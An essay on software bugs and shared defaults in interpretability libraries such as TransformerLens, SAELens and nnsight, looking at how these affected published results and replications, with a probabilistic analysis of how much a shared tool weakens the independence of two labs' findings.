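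Steering tests a different part of the claim, which is how the latent affects the output. In the graph server's instructions, the developers give Gemma-2-2B the French prompt "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au", switch off a latent labelled as French and add 350 to one labelled as Spanish. The most likely next word changes from "basket" to "baloncesto". This supports the labels as descriptions of the latents' effects, but a latent that promotes Spanish words could still become active for some other reason.

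Chen's audit was possible because Neuronpedia stores the text, the activations and the scoring model's answer for each excerpt. Anyone recalculating those activations needs to match Neuronpedia's use of a start token. For the GPT-2 excerpts, the median correlation between Chen's recalculated activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.978 with a start token and 0.082 without one.

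## Which bugs in these libraries reached many users, and what did they distort?

Early versions of TransformerLens computed noticeably wrong outputs for Llama 2. Version 1.11.0 reduced the errors in the model's logits from around 1 to around 0.0001, according to Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a security company's copy of the project's changelog. The same release began to require PyTorch 2.1.1, so it came out no earlier than November 2023, about four months after Llama 2's release.

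### How large is a logit error of 1?

The softmax function exponentiates each logit, so raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by *e*, or about 2.7. A token at 50% probability would go to 73%. An error of 0.0001 in the logit would move that token only to 50.0025%, a change too small to detect in any experiment.

The effect on a logit difference depends on whether both logits have the same error. If the logits for "John" and "Mary" are both 1 too high, their difference is still correct, but if one is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, the difference is off by 2 and the odds between the names are off by a factor of 7.4. Patching scores are less affected, because an error that is the same in the clean, corrupted and patched runs cancels out. In Nanda's example, the clean and corrupted runs are 7.014 apart, so an extra 1 in the patched run alone would raise the score by 0.14. The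 changelog gives only orders of magnitude for Llama 2, so it can't be used to work out how far any particular logit difference was off.

The TransformerLens developers knew that the problem affected more than one model. When they announced version 2.0 in 2024, they named the calculation of logits as one of two main problems with the library's models.

### The documented faults in order

The table lists bugs that could have reached anyone who used the affected model or function. Most of the TransformerLens dates come from *transformer-lens*, the release list on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages.

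| Date of fix | Version | Models | Fault | Size of error | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 or later | TransformerLens 1.11.0 | Llama 2 | Numerical errors | Logits off by about 1 | Unknown |
| 8 July 2024 | TransformerLens 2.2.0 | GPT-2 and others | Code did not match Hugging Face's exactly | No figure given | Unknown, possibly since 2022 for GPT-2 |
| 8 July 2024 | TransformerLens 2.2.0 | Models loaded at 4-bit precision | Attention output bias left out | The whole bias | Unknown |
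| 13 August 2024 | TransformerLens 2.3.1 (probably) | Gemma 2 9B | Wrong attention scale | Attention scores 7% too large | 36 days |
| 26 October 2024 | TransformerLens 2.8.1 | Llama 3.1 | Wrong rotary base | Depends on the distance between tokens | 4 days |
| 16 November 2024 | TransformerLens 2.9.0 | Bloom | Strange output when reusing stored keys and values | Visible in the text | Unknown |
| 14 December 2024 | TransformerLens 2.10.0 | Many | Small differences from Hugging Face | No figure given | Unknown |
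| Between 20 February and 15 May 2025 | TransformerLens 2.15.1 | Llama | A further rotary fault | No figure given | Unknown |
| Changed in July 2025 | Transformers 4.54 | Llama and Qwen | Layers return an array instead of a tuple | From none to a different result | Until each user adapted the code |
| 10 October 2025 | SAELens 6.14.1 | Any | Tutorial notebooks read the start-token setting from the wrong place | Depends on the SAE | Unknown |

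The last column shows how long new users received the faulty version. A researcher who installed TransformerLens 2.8.0 during its four days as the latest release could have kept using it for months, because research projects often freeze their library versions to keep results stable.

### Code that nearly matches

In TransformerLens 2.2.0, the developers rewrote the MLP and GPT-2 code to match Hugging Face exactly. In the release note, as copied by Safety, they promised much better accuracy "across the board" and urged everyone to update immediately. They also promised a large improvement in version 2.10.0. Most of the changes they list for that version replace einsum, a general function for multiplying arrays, with more specific operations.

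The old and new operations are mathematically identical, but their results can differ on a computer because rounding makes the order of additions matter. In one common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 2,048 plus 2 is 2,050. A transformer performs billions of additions, and these small discrepancies can build up from layer to layer.

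Rounding errors usually don't affect interpretability results. A head that raises a logit difference by 3 will still look important after an error of 0.0001. But rounding can matter where a program makes an all-or-nothing choice. If two tokens have logits of 10.00003 and 10.00000, an error of that size can change which one the model picks, and all the text generated after it may then differ. Rounding could also change whether ACDC keeps a connection whose effect is very close to its threshold.

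Version 2.2.0 had a different sort of mistake, in which the code left out an attention bias term. The size of the error depended on the model. Llama was unaffected because it has no attention biases, but in a model with large biases every attention layer would have written the wrong vector to the residual stream.

### Wrong constants

Attention heads divide each query-key score by a constant before applying the softmax. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, this constant should be √256, or 16. The published settings had √224, or 14.97, because they used the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads, which is 224. The Hugging Face user danielhanchen proposed the correction in *9B* and pointed to a matching change in Google's own code.

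The wrong constant makes every score 6.9% too large, which sharpens attention a little. If a head's correct scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, it gives the first token 88.1% of its attention. With the wrong constant, the first score is 2.14 and the share rises to 89.5%. One head would hardly change, but the error affects every head in all 42 layers.

TransformerLens added Gemma 2 in version 2.2.0 and probably corrected this constant in version 2.3.1, five weeks later. *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors* (Gerganov and Han, 2024) made the same correction on 14 July to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. The mistake began upstream of all these projects. Until it was corrected, two researchers could have found matching attention patterns in TransformerLens and nnsight even though both patterns were wrong.

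The wrong rotary base for Llama 3.1 affected something more specific. Llama encodes position by treating each query and key as pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison between two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles. Pair *i* in a head of size *d* turns by

base^(−2*i*/*d*) radians per token

so the base sets how quickly the rotation slows down from one pair to the next. Llama 3.1 uses a base of 500,000, whereas Llama 2 used 10,000. Suppose a loader gave Llama 3.1 the older value. In a head of size 128, pair 32 should turn by 0.0014 radians per token but would turn by 0.01. For tokens 100 positions apart, the angle would be 1 radian instead of 0.14. If the query and key numbers in this pair line up perfectly at distance zero, the pair should keep 99% of its contribution to the score at that distance, and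 would keep only 54%.

A one-token prompt would give the right output with any base, because a token's comparison with itself involves no distance. The middle pairs go wrong mostly at longer distances, so a head that attends to tokens several hundred positions back could appear broken in a model where it works well. The fix came only four days after TransformerLens added settings for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. It also added support for a second feature of these models, which slows the slowest pairs further to help with long texts.

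The release notes for version 2.15.1 describe its rotary change as minor and give no numbers. If that fault had been present since version 2.8.1, it lasted between four and seven months.

A loader can also replace a correct constant. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes a version of GPT-2 retrained to work without layer normalization. One commenter gives code for loading it into TransformerLens. The code disables normalization by setting the normally tiny constant under the square root to 10¹², which makes the divisor about a million for every activation. It has to do this after loading the model, because TransformerLens overwrites the constant with its own value. Anyone who omitted those lines would be studying the model with normalization switched back on, and might draw conclusions about the part that the retraining had removed.

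### When the reference is wrong

Hugging Face's code, the usual reference, has bugs too. In every second layer of Gemma 2, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. In *Can't repro MMLU*, dzhulgakov reported that the base model scored 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 71% with the window switched off. The exam's prompts were shorter than the window, so switching it off should not have changed the score.

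A loss of 13 points means the layers were computing something substantially different from what Google intended. nnsight would have passed those faulty activations to users unchanged. A correct version in another library would have failed a parity test against Hugging Face, and its developer might have searched their own correct code for the bug.

TransformerLens may have had its own mistake in the same part of the model. By February 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* listed a three-month-old report in which a user asked whether the library had the windowed and unrestricted layers of Gemma 2 in the wrong order. The report was still open and labelled "implementation-inaccuracy". If the order was wrong, only prompts longer than the window would be affected, since both kinds of layer see every earlier token in shorter prompts.

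The same list includes an open report that the two libraries put padding on different sides. Padding is filler that makes the prompts in a batch equally long. Padding on the left keeps the final word of every prompt in the last position, while padding on the right puts filler there for shorter prompts. A script that reads the last position of a right-padded shorter prompt therefore gets an activation of the expected length, but from filler.

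### Following the shapes in Transformers 4.54

The change to Llama and Qwen layers in Hugging Face's library can alter what a working experiment does. Suppose a researcher runs Llama-3.1-8B on 8 prompts of 10 tokens each. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, so each layer produces an array of size 8 × 10 × 4,096.

Researchers used `h = output[0]` to extract this array from the old tuple. Version 4.54 removed the tuple, so the same expression now returns the 10 × 4,096 block for the first prompt. The effect depends on the next line of code.

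| Next line | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `h[:, -1, :]` | Last token of every prompt, 8 × 4,096 | Error, because `h` has only two dimensions |
| `h[:, -1]` | Last token of every prompt, 8 × 4,096 | Last of the 4,096 numbers for each token in the first prompt |
| `h.mean(dim=0)` | Average over prompts, 10 × 4,096 | Average over the first prompt's tokens, 4,096 numbers |
| `h += v` | Adds the vector `v` to all 8 prompts | Adds `v` to the first prompt only |
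| `h[0, 3]` | Vector for token 3 of the first prompt | One number, entry 3 of the first prompt's first token |

The first two lines do the same thing in the old version. In the new version, a researcher who typed the final colon gets an error message and fixes the script. Without the colon, the code returns ten numbers, and the researcher may not notice the problem until a later step, if at all.

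The steering example, `h += v`, never raises an error, because PyTorch will add a vector of 4,096 numbers to every row of either array. Suppose the vector raises a score by 4 on each prompt that receives it. The average effect over the batch should be 4, but only one prompt in eight receives the vector, so the average is 0.5. The researcher might report that steering barely works. Testing the script on a single prompt would not reveal the problem, because the first prompt is then the whole batch.

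Activation patching can fail more completely. A researcher working with one prompt at a time saves `h[0, 3]` from the clean run and writes it to the same place in the corrupted run. Under the new version, `h[0, 3]` is a single number in both runs, so the sizes match and the code runs. That number belongs to the first token, which for Llama is normally the start token. Because the start token is the same in both runs, the patch has no effect, and every layer and position scores zero. A grid of exact zeros should make the researcher suspicious. But Qwen's tokenizer adds no start token, so if the two prompts begin with different words, the grid could contain small nonzero scores that look like a real null result.

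This fault originated in software beneath nnsight. Because nnsight passes on whatever a layer returns, code built on it broke even though nnsight worked as intended. The new loader in TransformerLens 3 is also exposed to such changes. Dumas had designed nnterp to return the same array whether or not a layer uses a tuple, and its checks caught the change on the first day. Each time it loads a model, nnterp checks the shapes of the outputs, whether attention weights sum to one, whether interventions change the output, and whether skipping a layer works as it should. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs.

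### Faults around sparse autoencoders

The faults that SAELens fixed in October 2025 were in the code around the SAEs. According to the notes for version 6.14.1, the tutorial notebooks read the start-token setting from an outdated place in the configuration. If a notebook uses the wrong setting, the SAE receives activations from different input than it was trained on. The next version, released the same day, fixed a mismatch between the Python function `run_evals()` and the command-line evaluation tool. They behaved differently by default, so two people could have reported different numbers for the same SAE without changing any option.

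Mistakes in flattening activations are especially hard to notice in SAEs trained on attention head outputs. In GPT-2 Small, the hook point `hook_z` holds a grid of 12 heads by 64 numbers, but the SAE needs a single list of 768, so the program has to flatten the grid and later restore it. If it read the grid by columns instead of rows, the second number in the list would come from the second head instead of the first. The SAE would train just as well and reach the same reconstruction error, because the order of its inputs doesn't affect training. But a researcher who assumed the usual order would misidentify which head a latent reads from.

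Many training programs join texts into one long stream, cut it into equal pieces, and add one start token to each piece. When a user keeps the texts separate, each text needs its own start token. Code written for the joined stream could omit some of these tokens, and the SAE would then learn from the unusual activations of whichever word came first.

### Crashes, small shifts and changed conclusions

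A bug that stops the program wastes time but rarely damages a result. TransformerLens 2.4.1, for example, removed an operation that caused an error when users asked for each head's separate output. Gibberish output is nearly as safe, because nobody would publish an analysis of it as normal behaviour. In *Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, mistovek016 reported that the model wrote mostly Chinese nonsense on a MacBook's graphics processor but worked normally on a rented Nvidia one. It is unclear from the report whether TransformerLens or PyTorch was at fault.

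Most of the accuracy fixes probably shifted results only slightly, judging by the type of change, since the developers gave few measurements. The wrong attention scale in Gemma 2 9B had a somewhat larger effect. It changed the scores in every layer, but only by a few percent, and a strong head would still have looked strong.

Three of the faults could plausibly have changed a conclusion. Logit errors of around 1 in Llama 2 are large compared with many effects that researchers measure. The wrong rotary base could have hidden an attention head that works over long distances, and the Transformers change could have reduced a real steering effect to almost nothing. None would have changed every experiment. For example, neither rotary fault affected studies of GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors instead of rotary embeddings.

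### Did any paper have to correct its results?

No published correction appears to trace a changed result to one of these fixes. The release notes and bug reports do not name an affected paper. Dumas does not say how many experiments the Transformers change broke or give examples, and some may never have been published.

The absence of corrections is weak evidence that published results are free of errors from these bugs. A correction requires someone to rerun a finished analysis with a newer version, notice that the results have changed, trace the change to the library, and publish the difference. Researchers have little reason to rerun an analysis, because the old script still gives the same results in its old environment. If they do rerun it and the logit difference changes from 3.1 to 2.8, they may attribute this to a different graphics card or random seed. Authors can also replace the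 figures in a preprint without explaining why.

There are also innocent explanations. Most of the faults affected particular models, and some lasted only days. Researchers may have caught the larger ones before publishing, since badly wrong logits would tend to make Llama 2 write worse text. Nobody seems to have checked the published papers to find out.

Such a survey would need the exact version of each library, the model, the numerical precision and the prompt length. If a paper reports using TransformerLens 2.8.0 with Llama 3.1 on 500-token prompts, readers can tell that the position encoding was wrong. They can't tell this if the paper mentions only TransformerLens and Llama 3.1, because it could have used the faulty release or any later one.

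## How do defaults spread between labs, and do replications use the same code?

A researcher can depend on TransformerLens without choosing it. The library behind Neuronpedia's circuit graphs, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), runs models through TransformerLens unless the user asks for nnsight. The nnsight option supports more models, but Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe it as slower and experimental, so most users have a reason to keep the default. Someone who traces a circuit on their own computer with the default is using TransformerLens's version of the model, whether or not their paper mentions it.

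### How one project's settings end up in another

Tutorials also spread settings. The first complete example in the SAELens tutorial trains an SAE on a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model of children's stories. Its penalty of λ = 5 may suit that model, but a beginner who copies the example to study Gemma uses the same penalty there.

For serious work, the SAELens developers suggest a better route. SAEs trained with the library usually come with a file of their training settings, `cfg.json`, whose values can be copied "as a starting point". The documentation's example is an SAE for Gemma 2B trained by Joseph Bloom, a co-author of SAELens. Copying the values is sensible because they have already worked for at least one person. But two labs that start from the same file and adjust it a little will probably train more similar SAEs than two that start from scratch, and their papers may present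 the settings as separate decisions.

Instruction files for coding agents can also pass on settings. Nous Research distributes a SAELens instruction file by Orchestra Research, which its Hermes agent reads before it trains or analyses an SAE. The table compares the file's settings with those in the SAELens tutorial and in Llamascopium, a separate SAE library that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University describes in *Train Sparse Autoencoders*.

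| Setting | SAELens tutorial | Agent file | Llamascopium guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity coefficient λ | 5 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 (default) |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Tokens per batch | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Width of the SAE | 16 times the input | 8 times the input | 8 times the input |
| Training tokens | 123 million | 100 million | 800 million |

The agent file's λ is far too small for the tutorial's loss, but it exactly matches Llamascopium's default. Neither project documents where it got the number. Both plausibly took it from the same older recipe. If so, the value was tuned for a different loss function and kept after the loss changed.

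A person or agent who copied this λ might notice that L0 was far too high and change it, since the file also gives a target of 50 to 200 active latents per token. An agent that doesn't check L0 will repeat the mistake for every user who asks. The file's instructions for agents also use the older TransformerLens loader for GPT-2 Small and `gpt2-small-res-jb`, the same published SAE as in the student's experiment. More such files are likely, since Neuronpedia now accepts them for its public catalogue of interpretability resources.

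Besides inheriting numerical defaults, Llamascopium relies on TransformerLens to extract activations and keeps its hook names, although it can also read from Hugging Face models directly. Llamascopium's guide strongly recommends 16-bit precision, and its example loads Pythia-160M that way through TransformerLens. If the wrapper leaves weight processing on, users who follow the guide will process weights in 16-bit precision, which TransformerLens warns against.

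Defaults also spread through pretrained artefacts. In circuit-tracer, a user who types `"gemma"` gets the transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 2, along with every setting used to train them.

Benchmarks can spread a way of describing models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained 86 small transformers, each containing a known circuit, so that researchers can check whether a circuit-finding method recovers it. They define those circuits in terms of attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark would therefore not show the advantage of a method that looks for directions shared by several heads, so developers who tune their methods on it may keep working with heads.

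### How many people use these tools?

There seems to be no count of how many papers use each library. The public figures measure other things, such as GitHub stars. SAELens has more than 1,100 stars, according to the agent file, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 794 stars and 98 forks for Neuronpedia's code in April 2026. A star is a bookmark, and people can add one without using the code. Stars probably understate Neuronpedia's reach, because people can read its labels in a browser without visiting the code repository.

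People had generated over 7,000 circuit graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. This count is closer to a measure of use, but it doesn't show how many people made the graphs or how many of the graphs contributed to a paper.

Literature reviews could measure how widely each library is used. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call TransformerLens "a key practical tool" for experiments on circuits. For each study they reviewed, they recorded the model's architecture, the technique, the scale, and whether an open-source implementation was available. If they had also recorded the library and its version, they could have reported how many studies used each one, at least for their sample.

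Researchers probably depend most on the shared tools when they work on small open models. By contrast, the interpretability company Goodfire modified an existing inference server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

### A reproduction with the same library

In 2024, Francesco Ortu and colleagues studied what a language model does when a prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives.

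In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), five researchers at the University of Amsterdam repeated the original study with the same library, TransformerLens, and the same weights for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. They also started from the original code, which was scattered over several branches. Many of the scripts needed substantial changes before they would run, and some contained errors that made the results differ from those in the original paper.

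Most of the findings held. In GPT-2 Small, attention favours the false answer most strongly in layers 7 and 9, by a logit difference of about 1.3, while no MLP favours it by more than about 0.7. The heads that help the true answer mainly suppress the copied word. To test this, the researchers multiplied two of these heads' attention to the false answer by 5. They call this an ablation, although it strengthens the connection. Ortu and colleagues had reported that this raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, and the Amsterdam team found a rise from 5% to 46%.

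This experiment is sensitive to one of TransformerLens's defaults. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the false answer. If the code follows the paper's formula, which does not rescale the other weights, multiplying that weight by 5 makes it 2.5, and the head's attention weights sum to 3 instead of 1. With raw weights, the head would then add the constant from its value bias three times. With TransformerLens's default processing, the loader has already moved that constant out of the head, so the model still adds it once. The effect on the 46% may be negligible, but we can't tell from the agreement between the studies, because both probably used the same default. Dotsinski and colleagues describe TransformerLens as preserving the original weights from Hugging Face, but the defaults change the model's weight matrices while preserving its predictions.

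The faults the Amsterdam team found were in the data. Ortu and colleagues said they kept only prompts that the model completes correctly without a contradicting statement. For Pythia, 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts met this condition, but for GPT-2 Small only 5,179 did. The team filtered the prompts again, and the main results still held.

The other problem was in the prompts, and it overturned the original study's claim that GPT-2 Small holds the true answer mainly at the subject of the sentence, such as "iPhone". More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and most of those named a product that begins with its maker's name, such as "Honda Aviator", so the correct answer was already in the prompt. For arts and entertainment, where names rarely reveal the answer, the true answer was not strong at the subject.

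GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which may have made this worse. With a shared matrix, a logit lens applied to the word "Honda" should tend to return "Honda", regardless of what the model knows about motorcycles. Pythia uses separate matrices, and the effect at the subject did not appear in either study's Pythia results.

The choice of heads also depended on the data. Boosting the same two heads made true answers outnumber false ones in only three subject areas: vehicles, electronics, and internet and telecom. Rephrasing the second half of the prompt as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 Small to 49.8%, about as much as boosting the heads did.

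The team then extended the study to Llama 3.1 8B. The two answers still competed, but almost nothing happened in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or boosting the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama spreads the work over more heads or that the logit lens misses the important ones.

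TransformerLens's own Llama code is another possible cause. At least part of the study dates from January 2025, before version 2.15.1 fixed a bug in how the library encodes position for Llama. The bug is probably not the explanation, because the prompts are short, which limits its effect. Running the experiment on the original Hugging Face model would show whether TransformerLens's code is responsible.

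### From private code to open tools

Researchers at a company make some findings with internal code, and other researchers then look for them with public software. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), for example, developed circuit graphs at Anthropic on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the Haiku experiments and can only check whether another model does the same thing.

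Hanna and colleagues did this with Gemma-2 2B. Anthropic had found that when Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represents Texas and then Austin. The researchers labelled the latents in a circuit graph for Gemma by hand and also found a group for Texas. They then multiplied the Texas latents by −4 while setting a group for California to 10 times its value on a similar prompt about Oakland. This changed the model's top answer from Austin, with a probability of 0.441, to Sacramento, with a probability of 0.303.

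The model, its transcoders and the underlying library all differed from Anthropic's, but the type of prompt, the algorithm and some of the people were the same. Two of the four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had also worked on the original, and the other two did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A researcher who expects to find Texas may label an ambiguous latent as Texas, whichever library they use. The intervention is better evidence, because a wrongly labelled group would be unlikely to change the answer to the capital of California, although the researchers still chose the strength of the intervention and the layers where they applied it.

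Goodfire's replication shared less with Anthropic's work. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 latents in total, and wrote its own code to build and prune the graphs. It used Anthropic's software only to display them. It also chose a task whose mechanism was already partly known. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and found neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

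Goodfire's graph contained latents that promote large numbers, but they did not behave quite like those neurons. The most influential one raised the scores of years after about 12 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Part of the difference could be because Goodfire selected its latents using a single prompt with the year 1711, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. Sparse training also favours latents that are active on few inputs, which could explain why some were so narrow. A shared bug probably doesn't explain the findings that agreed, because the two studies used different methods to find the units.

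The earliest SAE results for language models also came from separate groups. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported extracting interpretable features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which Anthropic had built for the purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion the same year. A shared library probably doesn't explain the agreement, since Anthropic had its own internal tools. But both groups used the same basic design, a ReLU encoder with a penalty on activity, so a weakness in that design could affect both results. Later work by the two groups is harder to treat as separate, because Cunningham and Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, both co-wrote the 2025 circuit-tracing paper.

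### What did the five circuit-tracing groups share?

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* in August 2025. The paper reports that several groups had reimplemented circuit graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. It lists three implementations besides Anthropic's own: circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's Attribute and Goodfire's internal code.

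Having three programs helps guard against programming mistakes. If circuit-tracer computed the strength of a connection incorrectly, Attribute would be unlikely to contain the same error. For a given model, set of transcoders and prompt, the algorithm specifies one exact value for each connection, so two correct programs should produce the same numbers apart from rounding. Comparing those numbers would be a much stricter test than checking whether the programs agree that Gemma has a Texas latent.

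The groups had a lot in common apart from code. They all followed Anthropic's method and worked on a few small models, mainly GPT-2, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Goodfire and EleutherAI uploaded graphs to Neuronpedia, which requires a file format that its developers based on Anthropic's. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that the groups had also released transcoders and training code for others to use.

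The joint post describes a problem that new code would not reveal. Other research suggests that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Circuit graphs for addition instead show a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues explain that transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so they can break the helix into pieces. A laboratory that wrote its own software and trained its own transcoders would probably still find the lookup table, and could mistake an error caused by the method for confirmation of the first laboratory's result.

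They are similarly unsure about rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine latents for several word endings, such as "-nt" and "-en". This could be how the models work or a side effect of how transcoders split features.

The people who maintain the tools have since begun to work more closely together. Developers of SAELens, circuit-tracer, nnsight, nnterp and Neuronpedia co-wrote *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Working together should help them find incompatibilities between their tools, but it also makes them more likely to adopt the same conventions, including any mistaken ones.

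### Is the library the most important thing they share?

The table compares the three replications for which the shared ingredients are clearest.

| | Copying or recalling a fact | Texas in the Dallas prompt | A later year than 1711 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | TransformerLens both times | Anthropic's own, then TransformerLens | Goodfire's own code for the graphs |
| Model | Same weights, then Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Gemma-2 2B | GPT-2 Small both times |
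| Prompts | Same source, filtered again | Same type | Same template |
| Reused code | Original scripts, repaired | Anthropic's display software | Anthropic's display software |
| People | Different | Two authors in common | Different company |
| Outcome | Most claims held, one did not | Same intermediate step | Related units that behaved differently |

The documented error in this small set, the false claim about GPT-2 in the first case, came from shared prompt data. Researchers using nnsight would have found the same effect at "Honda" if they had used the same list of products.

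Shared libraries still carry a risk. The Amsterdam team could find faults in the prompts because they examined them and tried new ones. But they kept TransformerLens, so a fault in it would have affected their results and the original results in the same way. A replication mostly tests what it changes, and few replications change only the library.

The method can affect a result more than the defaults or the code. When Miller and colleagues changed only the test for the indirect-object circuit, its score changed a lot. If an ordinary library bug changed a score that much, someone would probably notice.

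New code can introduce its own bugs. Nadaf (2026) wrote *reward-lens*, a library for reward models, which output a single score for a piece of text. TransformerLens's main functions assume that a model outputs a score for every word in a vocabulary, so Nadaf built on Hugging Face models and rewrote the hooks. The library adapts familiar methods (the logit lens, direct attribution and activation patching) to a single score. In two reward models, the components with the largest direct contributions were not the ones with the largest effects when patched. The rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This mismatch cannot come from a bug in TransformerLens, but it could come from one in the new hooks, which far fewer people have had a chance to check.

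## How much does a second result add when both labs used the same library?

Suppose two labs both report that a certain attention head in GPT-2 Small copies names. Call the hypothesis H and the reports E₁ and E₂. The reports are independent evidence about H if, once we know whether H is true, learning one report does not change the probability of the other:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

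P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

where the vertical bar means "given". Independent reports can still tend to agree. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, mention newspaper and radio reports of the same baseball game. These usually name the same winner because both depend on the game, but if we already know who won, a misprint in the newspaper tells us nothing about the radio.

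A shared library mainly invalidates the second equation. If the head does not copy names but the first lab reports that it does, the cause may be a fault in the library, which the second lab would share. A wrong report from the first lab therefore makes a wrong report from the second more likely.

The strength of evidence for a hypothesis H is its likelihood ratio, P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | not H). Multiplying the odds on H by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. We can multiply the ratios of separate reports if the reports are independent, but otherwise we have to work out the probability of the whole set under H and under not H.

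### An example with a tool that may be flawed

Suppose a sound tool reports an effect with probability 0.8 if the effect is real and 0.1 if it is not. There is also a probability of 0.1 that the tool is flawed, in which case it always reports the effect. These numbers are invented. The probability of one positive report is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 if the effect is real

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 if it is not

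and the likelihood ratio is 0.82 / 0.19, or 4.3. For two labs with separately built tools, we square both probabilities. For two labs with one tool, we square only the sound tool's rates, because the tool is either flawed for both labs or for neither:

0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 = 0.676 if the effect is real

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 = 0.109 if it is not

| Positive reports | Probability if real | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
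|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.82 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 81% |
| Two, separate tools | 0.672 | 0.036 | 18.6 | 95% |
| Two, shared tool | 0.676 | 0.109 | 6.2 | 86% |
| Three, separate tools | 0.551 | 0.007 | 80.4 | 99% |
| Three, shared tool | 0.561 | 0.101 | 5.6 | 85% |

Using the same library instead of separate ones hardly changes the probability of two positive results when the effect is real, but triples it when the effect is not real.

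A third positive report from the shared tool slightly weakens the evidence for the effect. A sound tool misses a real effect one time in five, so some labs should find nothing. Three positives in a row therefore begin to suggest that the tool has the flaw. After two positives, the probability of a third is 0.83 if the effect is real and 0.93 if it is not, because two positives without a real effect mean the tool is almost certainly flawed. Ten positives in a row would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

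A negative result from the third lab would help. A flawed tool always shows the effect, so a negative result would prove that the tool is sound, and the two positives and one negative together would have a ratio of 14.2.

### What the numbers depend on

The example assumes that the flaw is no more likely when the effect is real than when it isn't, and that errors made with a sound tool come from choices the labs make separately, such as their prompts. If both labs also used the same prompts, they would tend to get the same wrong result even with a sound tool.

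The result is very sensitive to the probability of a flaw:

| Probability of a flaw | One report | Two, separate tools | Two, shared tool | Three, shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4 | 54.1 | 32.3 | 47.0 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 18.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

If the second lab uses the same tool, its result adds almost nothing at 30% but a great deal at 1%, where the evidence starts to weaken only with the fourth report.

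The weakening also depends on the sound tool sometimes missing a real effect. If it always detected one, the ratios for one, two and three reports from a shared tool would be 5.3, 9.2 and 9.9. Unanimous reports would no longer be suspicious, but each new report would add less than the one before.

Some faults hide effects instead of creating them. If a flawed tool never reported an effect, a positive report would prove the tool sound, and two positive reports would favour a real effect by a ratio of 64 whether or not the labs shared a tool. Two negative reports would favour "no effect" by a ratio of 10.6 with separate tools and 6.1 with a shared one. The change in Transformers 4.54 that left most prompts in a batch unsteered is this kind of fault, so it casts much more doubt on two labs' finding that steering is ineffective than on two labs' finding that it works.

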